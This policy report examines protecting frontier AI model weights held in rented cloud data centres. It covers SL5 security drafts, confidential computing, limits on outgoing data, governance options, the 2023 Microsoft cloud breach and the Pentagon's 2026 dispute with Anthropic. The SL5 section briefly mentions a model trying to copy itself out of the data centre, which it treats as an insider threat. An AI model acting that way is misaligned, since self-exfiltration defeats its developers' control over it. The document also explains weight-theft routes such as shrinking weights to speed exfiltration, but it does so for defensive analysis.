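| Buildings | Chooses sites and negotiates the right to inspect them | Guards the site, logs visitors, searches for hidden devices |
| Access to weights | Decides which staff and programs may use them | Restricts its own administrators |
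| Encryption keys | Sets the conditions for releasing a key | Often runs the key-management service |
| Outgoing data | Says how much traffic the work needs | Installs the limit and watches the traffic |
| Staff | Vets researchers and engineers | Vets technicians and administrators |
| Break-ins | Looks for strange use of the model | Looks for strange behaviour in machines and networks |

A developer that controls the encryption keys can make every stored copy of its model unreadable by destroying the keys. Encryption protects the weights if someone steals a disk. It does much less against a rogue administrator, who may be able to read the weights from a machine's memory while the chips are using them. Attackers can also steal keys. In 2023, intruders used a stolen signing key to get into Microsoft's cloud.

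The measures that Nevo and colleagues call urgent include keeping copies of the weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them. Selling a model through several clouds makes both harder. On Amazon's Bedrock, for instance, the model runs in accounts that Amazon controls, so the developer's monitoring of its own staff doesn't cover those accounts. A thief needs only one copy and will look for the least protected one.

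RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable. Nevo and colleagues suggest easing the conflict with better interfaces that would let researchers experiment on a model without being able to copy it.

### Encrypting the weights while the model runs

Confidential computing is meant to protect weights while they are in use, which ordinary encryption does not do. The developer sends encrypted weights to a chip with a sealed-off area, called a trusted execution environment. The chip produces a report of which software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The developer's key server compares this report with the expected software and releases the decryption key only if they match. The chip decrypts the weights inside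 the sealed area and encrypts anything that leaves it, so an administrator of the surrounding machine should see only encrypted data.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next important step for protecting weights, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of requirements for SL5, still find gaps in the security of chips on sale. Memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a secure area in a separate processor, so a flaw there could expose the weights. Manufacturers also don't count physical attacks among the threats they defend against. This omission matters to a developer that rents, because the cloud provider's technicians handle the hardware every day.

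A subtler attack could combine several permitted operations, each harmless alone, into a sequence that leaks the weights. To prevent this, the chip could verify the whole sequence of tasks. Another remedy would be to allow only pre-checked bundles of operations. Developers could arrange this without the chip maker, but it would make their software harder to write. Thiergart and colleagues warn that new hardware features take years to develop, so developers have to press chip makers for them while the chips are still being designed.

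Confidential computing also limits what a cloud provider can do as a point of control. A provider that can't read the memory can't steal the weights from it, but it also can't check what the customer is running. It could still measure the customer's use from outside and turn the chips off.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Another defence assumes that an intruder will reach the weights and tries to make removing them slow. One terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so over a connection of one gigabit a second the transfer takes

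8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^9 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

If outbound traffic is limited to one megabit a second, copying a terabyte of model weights takes about 93 days. An intruder who could otherwise have finished in an afternoon has to go unnoticed for that long. The cloud provider can help detect the theft without reading the data, because a steady flow to an unfamiliar address is suspicious in itself.

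The limit has to be in the hardware, because an intruder with an administrator's password could remove a software limit. Even with a hardware limit, copying the weights out could take less than 93 days. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the file to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality, and cuts the time to about 23 days. An intruder who finds a second way to send data out could halve that.

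Nevo and colleagues report a heated debate about limiting how fast data can leave the machines. Some experts thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to it. How useful or disruptive a limit is depends largely on what the machines are used for. At four bytes for each token (a word or part of one), one megabit a second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, which is plenty for a group of researchers reading a model's answers. A service that sends 50 tokens a second to each of a million users needs 1.6 gigabits a second, which is enough to move a terabyte out in 83 minutes.

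If the service spread its users over 100 sites and limited each site to 16 megabits a second, a thief at any one site would need almost six days to copy the weights out. But there would then be 100 copies of the weights to protect. Such limits also don't prevent distillation, which uses the model's answers rather than the weights.

### Buildings, chips and staff at SL5

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the participants include AI companies, data-centre operators, chip providers and national security leaders. The draft thanks security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former head of security at Google Cloud, who may not agree with all of it. Its provisional list names nobody who worked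 for AWS, Microsoft or Google at the time, although their buildings would have to change the most. Others may have taken part without wanting to be named.

The attacker in the draft is equivalent to 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and techniques years ahead of anything publicly known. To resist this attacker, the developer would run the model on a network with no outside connection. The weights would sit inside that network in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, with machines that run only tested and signed software and physical limits on outgoing data.

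The buildings would follow the American government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. People would enter through two sets of doors, one at a time. Shielding would stop attackers from reconstructing data from the radio signals that electronics give off. It is difficult to add later, and operators are now building data centres faster than ever, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the policy institute IAPS. Any data centres built without shielded rooms may never be suitable for SL5.

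Staff would fall into five tiers of vetting and monitoring, based on what they can access. Only the top tier could enter the protected areas unescorted, always in pairs, and two people would have to approve critical operations on the weights. In a rented data centre, a technician replacing a failed chip would therefore need to be in the top tier or have an escort. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting is enough against this kind of attacker. Employers can interview referees, but they can't search intelligence files for signs that a foreign service has recruited someone.

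Isolation would also interfere with training across several sites. A full exchange of updates for a trillion-weight model, about two terabytes, would take about 185 days over a link of one megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues mention carrying encrypted disks between buildings once a day as a speculative alternative, and they accept that training across sites might be impossible under their rules.

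The design is for models that a developer uses internally, above all to automate its own AI research. If the developer also sold the same model through a cloud marketplace, it would leave a less protected copy outside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues expect internal research to account for a growing share of the value of frontier models, which would make such isolation easier to afford. They also count a model that tries to copy itself out of the data centre as a kind of insider, but leave measures specific to that threat for a later version.

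The Institute for Progress (IFP) has proposed that the American government build such sites itself. It would start with small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them. These could also house, in an emergency, a model whose importance becomes clear only after training. Full-size data centres would follow, owned by the government and run with private partners, much as the Energy Department's national laboratories are. Cloud providers would then be contractors on government sites. The full-size centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, well below what Anthropic alone has committed to its cloud providers.

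Securing the weights would still leave a developer's methods exposed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), explains that weights can be gathered on a few servers, while ideas are spread across code, documents and people's heads. Someone can also give an idea away in conversation, which limits on data transfers would not stop. At the highest security levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, which many researchers would probably dislike more than physical security measures.

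### What developers claim about their security

*The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that outsiders can't say exactly which RAND security level any company has reached. It cites one explicit claim, from Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5, that Google's security had "been aligned with RAND SL2". That claim doesn't cover any insiders, because RAND leaves them out of the threats that SL2 should stop. Google owns its data centres, so its insiders include both the people who run the cloud and the people who build the model.

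Even a claim of SL3 could be ambiguous when a developer rents its machines. Nevo and colleagues give company employees as their example of insiders, so a developer might count only its own staff. But their SL3 measures also require suppliers to be as secure as the developer, and the cloud provider is one of the most important suppliers because it owns the machines. Counting the provider's staff as insiders too fits the purpose of SL3 better, and it means a developer can't claim SL3 unless its cloud provider also protects the weights from its own administrators.

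*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, compares the published security frameworks of several companies. The companies measure dangerous capabilities differently, set different thresholds for tightening security, and draw on different standards. Google strengthened its protection when a Gemini model approached the point where it could help with damaging cyberattacks. Anthropic announced stronger protection in May 2025, after saying it could not rule out that its latest Claude model could help someone develop biological weapons. The companies had evidently thought about the problem, but their frameworks are hard to rank against one another.

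IFP was harsher about the commitments it reviewed. It said that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies often revise these commitments, so claims from 2025 are poor evidence of how well they protect their current models.

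### Do companies spend too little?

The main argument for government involvement is that competition leads developers to neglect security. According to IFP, this happens because a company bears only part of the harm when someone compromises its model, and because it falls behind if it spends heavily on security while its rivals don't. AI Frontiers adds that some security work, such as fixing flaws in widely used open-source software, also benefits competitors, so each company is tempted to leave it to the others.

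Theft of a model's weights also harms the developer, which may have spent a billion dollars or more on the model. A leak would damage its reputation with customers and investors. Mitch and colleagues note that leading developers also have the money and expertise to protect themselves, and that several have voluntarily published security commitments.

A security programme can cost a developer more than it saves them and still be worth its price to society. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme costs $300 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft from 10 percent to 5. If a theft would cost the developer $4 billion, the programme saves the developer an average of $200 million a year, so a company that considers only its own finances won't buy it. If the theft would also cost everyone else $20 billion, the total saving averages $1.2 billion a year, four times the programme's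 price.

On this reasoning, companies should reach SL2 and much of SL3 without being told to, since the likely thieves at those levels are criminals and competitors, whose thefts would hurt the companies directly. The gap should be widest at SL4 and SL5, because a foreign intelligence service that steals a model quietly may never take a customer from its developer, and defending against it slows research most.

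There is little direct evidence that AI developers underinvest in security. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees who described a lax approach to safety and security at leading AI companies, but former employees with complaints are not a representative sample. AI Frontiers reports that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models, and that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. These incidents show that security failed, but they don't prove that the companies had spent too little on it. Without figures for what developers spend on guarding their weights, the claim that they underinvest rests more on economic reasoning than on evidence.

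The cloud provider's incentives are mixed too. Amazon owns roughly 9 percent of Anthropic, so a theft that took $10 billion off Anthropic's value would cost Amazon about $900 million, plus some of the fees it earns from reselling Claude. Other shareholders would bear most of the loss, and customers who lost confidence in Claude might move to Amazon's own models. The harm to Amazon's reputation would probably worry it more, since the banks and government agencies that rent its computers would want to know how the thief got in.

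### Four ways to govern security

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, health records and payment cards, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. From these they developed three schemes for enforcing security standards and a fourth approach based on voluntary cooperation. The ratings are their own judgements.

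| Approach | Who would run it | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards required by law | A new institute in the Commerce Department | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | The government's existing cloud-approval programme, extended to AI | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of developers | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
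| Self-regulation with government help | Each company, with agencies assisting | Low | Low | Low |

Standards required by law would cover every developer of high-risk models. Inspectors could visit, government hackers could test the defences, and the institute could fine a company or suspend its operations. Mitch and colleagues think this is the only one of the four options that could reliably impose protection against state attackers. It would need an act of Congress, and strict requirements could slow research or keep smaller companies out of the market. China's developers might not face similar rules. In the industries Mitch and colleagues studied, regulators mostly used penalties as a threat and gave companies time to fix problems first.

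Authorisation for federal use would make security a condition of selling AI to government agencies. It could build on FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services. A company that found the requirements too heavy could choose not to apply. This is also the main weakness of the approach, because a developer with enough private customers could ignore it. Mitch and colleagues point out that agencies can already use frontier models through approved clouds, even if the developer does not apply the full set of controls to the systems on which it builds the models. The approval covers the place where an agency uses the model, and a thief might instead target the systems used to train it.

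An industry consortium would know what is practical, and companies might take rules more seriously if they had written them themselves. The payment-card industry already runs its security standard this way. But card companies can stop a shop from accepting cards, while an AI consortium could do little more than publicly withdraw a certificate. It would also be tempted to set requirements low enough for its least enthusiastic member to meet.

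Self-regulation burdens companies least. Agencies could still give them help they can't easily get elsewhere, such as secret intelligence about attackers, realistic tests by government hackers, and background checks on staff. Only companies that want the help would benefit, and each would continue to choose its own standards.

The first three schemes put the duties on developers. A developer that rents data centres would have to pass many of these duties on to its cloud provider by contract. Anthropic, with its hundreds of billions in committed spending, probably has the bargaining power to make Microsoft or Google change how they run a data centre, but a young company may not. A law could avoid this problem by placing duties directly on the cloud provider, as European law already does for parts of the provider's security.

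### What National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 requires

The American government has so far gone furthest with the fourth approach. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA until 3 October to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, testing defences together, helping to vet staff, and improving the physical and digital security of data centres. Agencies may also pay for security research that companies can't carry out alone, and offer technical support like that given to defence contractors.

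Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) connects the memorandum to worries about China, which the White House had accused in April of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. The memorandum does not oblige developers or cloud providers to join a partnership, and Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* also describes the effort as voluntary. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may need the government's help with vetting to reach SL5. This help would be most useful if it also covered the cloud providers' technicians, which the memorandum's wording allows but does not require.

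The memorandum also required a plan within 90 days for giving national security agencies enough computing power, including new high-security AI facilities if Congress funds them. Officials had 120 days to draw up basic AI security practices for those agencies. Although the government wants cloud providers and developers to be able to cut off a thief's access, another provision seeks to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or change it significantly without the government's approval.

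Outsiders cannot easily judge how far agencies have carried out the work on data centres, because the memorandum requires no public report on the partnerships and provides for a classified annex. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written a month after the memorandum was signed, suggests that Congress may want to oversee the work.

Public standards are developing separately, under the administration's earlier AI Action Plan. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and CAISI, compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and identifies threats that existing guidance misses. The draft is voluntary and covers computers, storage and networks, leaving buildings, power systems, suppliers and staff to other work. The agenda for a related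 workshop (NIST, 2026) includes talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a CAISI framework for data-centre security, and a talk by an AWS engineer.

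## The 2023 breach of Microsoft's cloud and the reporting of cloud flaws

A developer that stores model weights in a rented data centre depends on the cloud provider's log-in system to keep intruders out. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government got past Microsoft's log-in system and read the email of senior American officials. The case shows in unusual detail how a large cloud provider's security can fail, although the hackers did not take AI models. The main account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a group of government officials and industry experts that studied major cyber incidents for the Department of Homeland Security, interviewed 20 organisations, and Microsoft cooperated fully.

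### A stolen key and a flaw

The hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts around the world. Their victims included the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

When someone signs in to a cloud service, the log-in system issues a token, a digital pass that the rest of the service accepts. Microsoft signs its tokens with secret keys so that nobody else can make them. Storm-0558 had somehow obtained a signing key from 2016 and was using it to make its own tokens. The key was meant only for consumer accounts such as Hotmail, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the hackers use it to open practically any mailbox on Exchange Online, the company's business email service.

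Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But it replaced consumer keys by hand, and it stopped altogether that year after the process was linked to a major cloud outage. Stopping was meant to prevent another outage, but it increased the risk of a break-in. Microsoft also had no automatic warning that an old key was still active.

A forged token could also defeat some protections around model weights. For example, encrypting stored weights does little good if the key-management service releases the decryption key to anyone the log-in system recognises. The board found that Storm-0558 could have used the stolen signing key to enter some other Microsoft cloud applications, though Microsoft was confident that the group had not.

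### A customer finds the intruders

The State Department discovered the intrusion on 16 June 2023, when its analysts saw alerts from a rule they had written to detect unusual access to mailboxes. The rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", used a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. It had raised false alarms before, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to realise that someone was signing tokens with one of its own keys.

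Most victims had no premium licence, so they lacked the detailed logs needed to reconstruct what had happened. Microsoft switched on detailed logging for them but couldn't supply earlier records. It first told the Commerce Department that the hackers had taken data on 21 June, then later produced logs showing that they had access from 6 June. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre couldn't verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. The centre also spent two days collecting victims' devices because Microsoft's first theory of the breach was mistaken.

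Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, and law and contracts limited what it could tell the government without the victims' consent. Some victims mistook its warnings for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email telling him to change his password looked fraudulent, and he learned from the FBI a month later that hackers had been in his account.

Investigators got some of their best evidence from another hosting company, an American provider that had rented the hackers a server. The government used a legal order to get a copy of the server's disk, which revealed more about what the hackers had tried to do. Heim and colleagues had this kind of help in mind when they proposed that cloud providers keep records.

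### The board's findings

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It criticised the old key, the missing warnings, and the company's failure to notice the theft on its own. In 2021, Microsoft had also let an engineer from a newly acquired company connect to its network without noticing that Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's laptop. Microsoft suspects that this led to the theft of the key but has no direct evidence.

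Microsoft's public statements also troubled the board. In September 2023 the company wrote that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory made when a program fails. It soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, and admitted this to the board in November. It corrected the public statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions. Until then, customers could reasonably believe that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw, when it didn't know how the hackers had got the key or whether they had taken others.

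Other large cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for instance, had rebuilt its log-in systems after a 2009 attack by a group linked to Storm-0558. Google now records every token it issues where possible, so it can reject forged ones. The board learned about these systems from Microsoft's competitors, but the evidence of Microsoft's failures doesn't depend on the comparison.

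The board advised all cloud providers to replace keys automatically and often, limit what any one key can open, and keep better records of who has used it. It also advised them to give customers free logs of all access to their data and to keep the logs for at least six months. The logs would cover access by the provider's own staff, which is especially useful to an AI developer worried about a rogue administrator. Free logs would be less useful to organisations without analysts like the State Department's, since the board heard that few customers examined such data closely.

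The board also recommended that providers report suspected attacks by foreign states to the US government, even where no law requires it, and promptly correct false statements. It wanted CISA to check every year which security practices the major providers had adopted, and to publish the results, including any refusals to answer. The board had no power to make the providers or CISA do any of this.

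### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, replaced others, and corrected the flaw that had let a consumer key open business accounts. Microsoft had also stopped charging extra for the detailed logs by the time the board reported. In November 2023 it began a wider programme, the Secure Future Initiative. One goal, according to Microsoft's *Setting the standard for vulnerability response*, was to halve the time between confirming a cloud flaw and fixing it.

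Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, credited Microsoft with "significant effort" to replace outdated systems and improve its basic security. He had served on the board, so he had no obvious reason to flatter the company, but he wrote days after the report came out, too early to judge the results. In January 2024 Microsoft had disclosed another intrusion, by hackers whom the American government links to Russian intelligence. The hackers accessed senior staff's email and some of the company's source code.

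### The end of the board

On 20 January 2025 the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamin Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including those of the board. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he cited "eliminating the misuse of resources". The board was then investigating how Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into nine American telecoms companies. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) quotes a dismissed member saying that the board had needed a few years to work out how to investigate. A former member expected that any successors would have to start again.

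The old board had weaknesses too. It couldn't choose its own cases or compel anyone to give evidence, so another company in Microsoft's position could have refused to cooperate. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that Representative Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, objected to the lack of safeguards against conflicts of interest. Some members came from industry, so a board could easily include a competitor of the company under review. Four Democratic senators nevertheless asked the department to bring the board back, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*.

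The seats were still empty in November 2026, when Microsoft's email service faltered worldwide for most of a day. Microsoft said this was not an attack. In its preliminary report, the company blamed a defect in a July repair, a surge of traffic, and servers that were already offline. At the worst point, more than 80 percent of the servers stopped responding. No independent body has examined Microsoft's account. The old board might not have examined it either, since none of its three completed reviews concerned an accidental outage.

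Two bills would create a successor. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, proposed an independent board that could compel evidence. In November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, proposed a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that lawmakers also want closer coordination between CISA and technology providers. Both bills are in committee. Like the Remote Access Security Act, they will lapse in early January 2027 unless they pass before then.

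### Why many cloud flaws have no public record

Companies that find a flaw in software usually register it in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which gives each flaw a public identifier. Customers can then look up the flaw and install the fix. Cloud providers install fixes themselves, so they long saw no need to tell anyone about the flaws. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) describes this as the common view in the industry.

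| | Software on a customer's own machines | A cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| Who installs the repair | The customer | The provider |
| Public identifier | Usual | Often missing if customers need do nothing |
| Who knows of the flaw before publication | The maker and whoever found it | The provider and whoever found it |
| Can the customer test the repair? | Usually, on its own copy | Usually not |

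In June 2024 Microsoft promised to issue CVE identifiers for critical cloud flaws even when customers had nothing to install. Google made a similar promise that year, described in SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. The Cyber Safety Review Board had asked for identifiers for all cloud flaws, not only critical ones. The CVE programme's revised rules encourage but do not require disclosure of any flaw that could cause significant harm. Providers such as Microsoft can issue identifiers themselves, so the company responsible for a flaw often also judges how serious it is and whether to publish it.

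Customers who do get a notice may get it long after the event. Google Cloud patched one serious flaw on 11 December 2025, but the flaw's identifier dates from 2026. In July 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* listed a critical flaw in three services for data and programming. The flaw could have let one customer take over another's repository, a store of code and files. Google had already dealt with it, and according to the notice, customers did not need to do anything.

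After a cloud provider fixes a flaw, a customer may still want to know whether anyone used it before the repair. An AI developer, for example, would want to check whether an intruder had copied its model weights. Outside researchers found several flaws in Azure Machine Learning, a service for building and running AI models, and Microsoft (2024) disclosed them about five weeks after fixing them.

Checking the repair is even harder, because customers don't have the provider's software and testing an attack on a live cloud could affect other tenants. After a series of Microsoft cloud flaws in May 2026, including one with the maximum severity score of 10, Security Point Break (2026) noted that customers could examine their own logs and settings but otherwise had to trust the fix. Even CISA could reproduce only part of the 2023 attack, because it didn't have the stolen key. A large developer may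 be able to get fuller information by contract, but that doesn't help the provider's other customers.

### Proposals for disclosure

*Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, Sara Ann Brackett's 2026 brief for the Atlantic Council, argues that voluntary disclosure distorts the public record. CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used is a useful guide to what is urgent because it is short. In March 2026 it had 1,551 entries, against 339,010 in the main American vulnerability database. But a flaw can't enter the catalogue without a CVE identifier, so CISA can't use the catalogue to warn the public about a cloud flaw that the provider never registered.

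Brackett wants the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director to lead a government-backed system for sharing data on cloud flaws. The system would also cover less serious flaws, common configuration mistakes, and attackers' methods. She would prioritize weaknesses shared by several providers, which nobody now tracks systematically. In July 2025, for example, researchers disclosed a flaw that put customers of many cloud providers at risk. It was in Nvidia software that those providers use to keep AI programs separated from the rest of the machine.

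The Atlantic Council brief also recommends that Congress revive the review board with more staff and the power to compel evidence, fund the public databases properly, and renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under its proposals, any new board for AI incidents would also cover the cloud, and the United States and Britain would align their disclosure practices first with each other, then with the European Union's. Brackett doesn't specify which flaws a provider would have to publish or how soon, and those details would largely determine how burdensome the system would be.

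The government has not created such a system. Rosenzweig (2026) reports in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that the office Brackett wants to put in charge of it has no director. A 2022 law on critical infrastructure would require companies to report serious incidents to CISA, which postponed its final rule to May 2026. But that law concerns attacks, so it would not make a provider publish a flaw it found and fixed before anyone exploited it.

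### Why providers keep some flaws private

Publishing a flaw before it is fixed can show attackers where to look. This concern has become more pressing as AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them. According to a letter from Rep. Latta's office, more than 99 percent of the flaws Anthropic had found with its Mythos model were still unpatched on 7 April 2026, and Anthropic withheld details for this reason. Most of these flaws were not specific to the cloud. The risk to unpatched systems justifies delaying publication until a flaw is fixed, but not withholding it afterwards.

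Providers also say that too many notices waste customers' time. Microsoft concedes that some customers don't want notices that require no action, and it has added a filter that lets them ignore such notices. More reports would also add to the growing backlog at the main vulnerability database, but that is a reason to fund the database.

Companies may also hesitate because they don't yet know what happened. In 2023 Microsoft delayed contacting CISA until it was more certain of the facts. Waiting can prevent false alarms, though in this case Microsoft still published a wrong explanation. Companies have a commercial reason to hesitate too, because a provider that reports every flaw can look less secure than a rival that reports few. A reporting rule that applied to all providers would remove that disadvantage.

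### Better defences, larger failures

Most customers would probably be less secure if they ran everything themselves. Few could have analysed the 2023 attack alone, but once Microsoft understood it, the company could cancel one key and shut the hackers out of every affected organisation at once. The Atlantic Council brief also warns that newer AI-focused clouds may lack the security experience of the largest providers, and that developers short of chips may rent from them anyway.

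Sharing a cloud provider also makes failures larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 organisations each have a 5 percent chance of a break-in every year, so that on average 50 of them suffer one. If they all move to a provider with a 1 percent annual chance of a failure that exposes everyone, the average falls to 10 a year, but all 1,000 break-ins happen at once, about once a century. The government would find that year much harder to handle than any year under the old arrangement. Storm-0558 had access on roughly this scale but used it on only 22 organisations, partly because the hackers wanted to avoid detection, according to Microsoft.

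Spreading a model across several clouds protects against outages but makes theft more likely. If each of three clouds is down one day in 1,000, and the failures are unrelated, all three are down together one day in a billion. But if each has a 1 percent chance per year of having the weights stolen, the chance of a theft from at least one is almost 3 percent per year.

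## The Pentagon's 2026 supply-chain designation of Anthropic and the position of its cloud providers

A developer that rents its computers can lose them if someone pressures its cloud providers. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the American military could deal with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military, rent computers to Anthropic and sell its Claude models. The dispute began over a contract. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which the court ruled mostly for Anthropic on facts the two sides largely agreed on.

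### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic received clearance for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means to enforce them.

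In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

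Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation in his own post, adding that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

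### The written orders were narrower

On 4 March Anthropic received two letters, each relying on a different law. According to Quartz (2026), the Pentagon had never used the supply-chain designation against an American company before.

One letter cited section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code. Congress passed this law in 2010 because it feared that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert the military's most sensitive computer systems, for example by hiding malicious code in a component. The law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons. The other letter cited section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). That law defines supply-chain risk more broadly, to include the risk that "any person" might manipulate an information-technology product.

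| Measure | What it forbids | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | Any use of Anthropic's technology by federal agencies | A permanent injunction covers agencies' enforcement |
| Hegseth's post | Any commercial activity between military contractors and Anthropic | A court has held it unlawful |
| Letter under section 3252 | Anthropic products in national security systems, whether from Anthropic or through another contractor | A permanent injunction blocks it |
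| Letter under section 4713 | Anthropic products in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Hegseth's post therefore went much further than the letters. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei told customers that the designation covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. He had an obvious interest in reassuring them, but *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (2026), from the outside law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, also advised that Hegseth's claim exceeded the plain terms of section 3252. The government later conceded in court that the ban on all commercial activity had no statutory basis.

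Even so, Hegseth never withdrew the post, and a government lawyer refused in March to accept an injunction against it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce the ban quietly by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. A contractor that relied on the narrower letters was probably right about the law but still risked losing business.

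The letters also left some cases unresolved. If a Microsoft engineer used Claude to correct a few lines of code in a product sold to everyone, including the Pentagon, Hegseth's post would forbid it. Section 3252 probably would not, since the engineer isn't supplying Claude for a national security system. But on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic products from all its systems within 180 days and told officials to write the prohibition into all defence contracts. Trade associations told the court that their members faced a "compliance crisis" over products that already contained work done with Claude's help.

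### What Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have had to do

Under the narrow reading, a cloud provider had to keep Claude out of its Pentagon work but could continue its other business. Under the broad reading, it would have had to stop selling Claude to anyone, stop renting computers to Anthropic, and probably stop investing in it. Hegseth didn't explain whether a company could keep Anthropic shares it already owned.

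| Provider | Narrow reading | Broad reading | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Remove Claude from Pentagon work on Bedrock and on GovCloud, its cloud for government customers | End all sales of Claude, Anthropic's use of AWS, and new investment | Kept Claude on both for other work and helped Pentagon customers switch |
| Google | Remove Claude from Pentagon work on Vertex AI | End all sales of Claude, Anthropic's use of Google's cloud and AI chips, and new investment | Kept Claude on Vertex AI for non-defence work |
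| Microsoft | Withhold Claude from the Pentagon in Microsoft 365, GitHub and Foundry | Remove Claude from those products for everyone and end Anthropic's use of Azure | Kept Claude in all three for customers other than the Pentagon |

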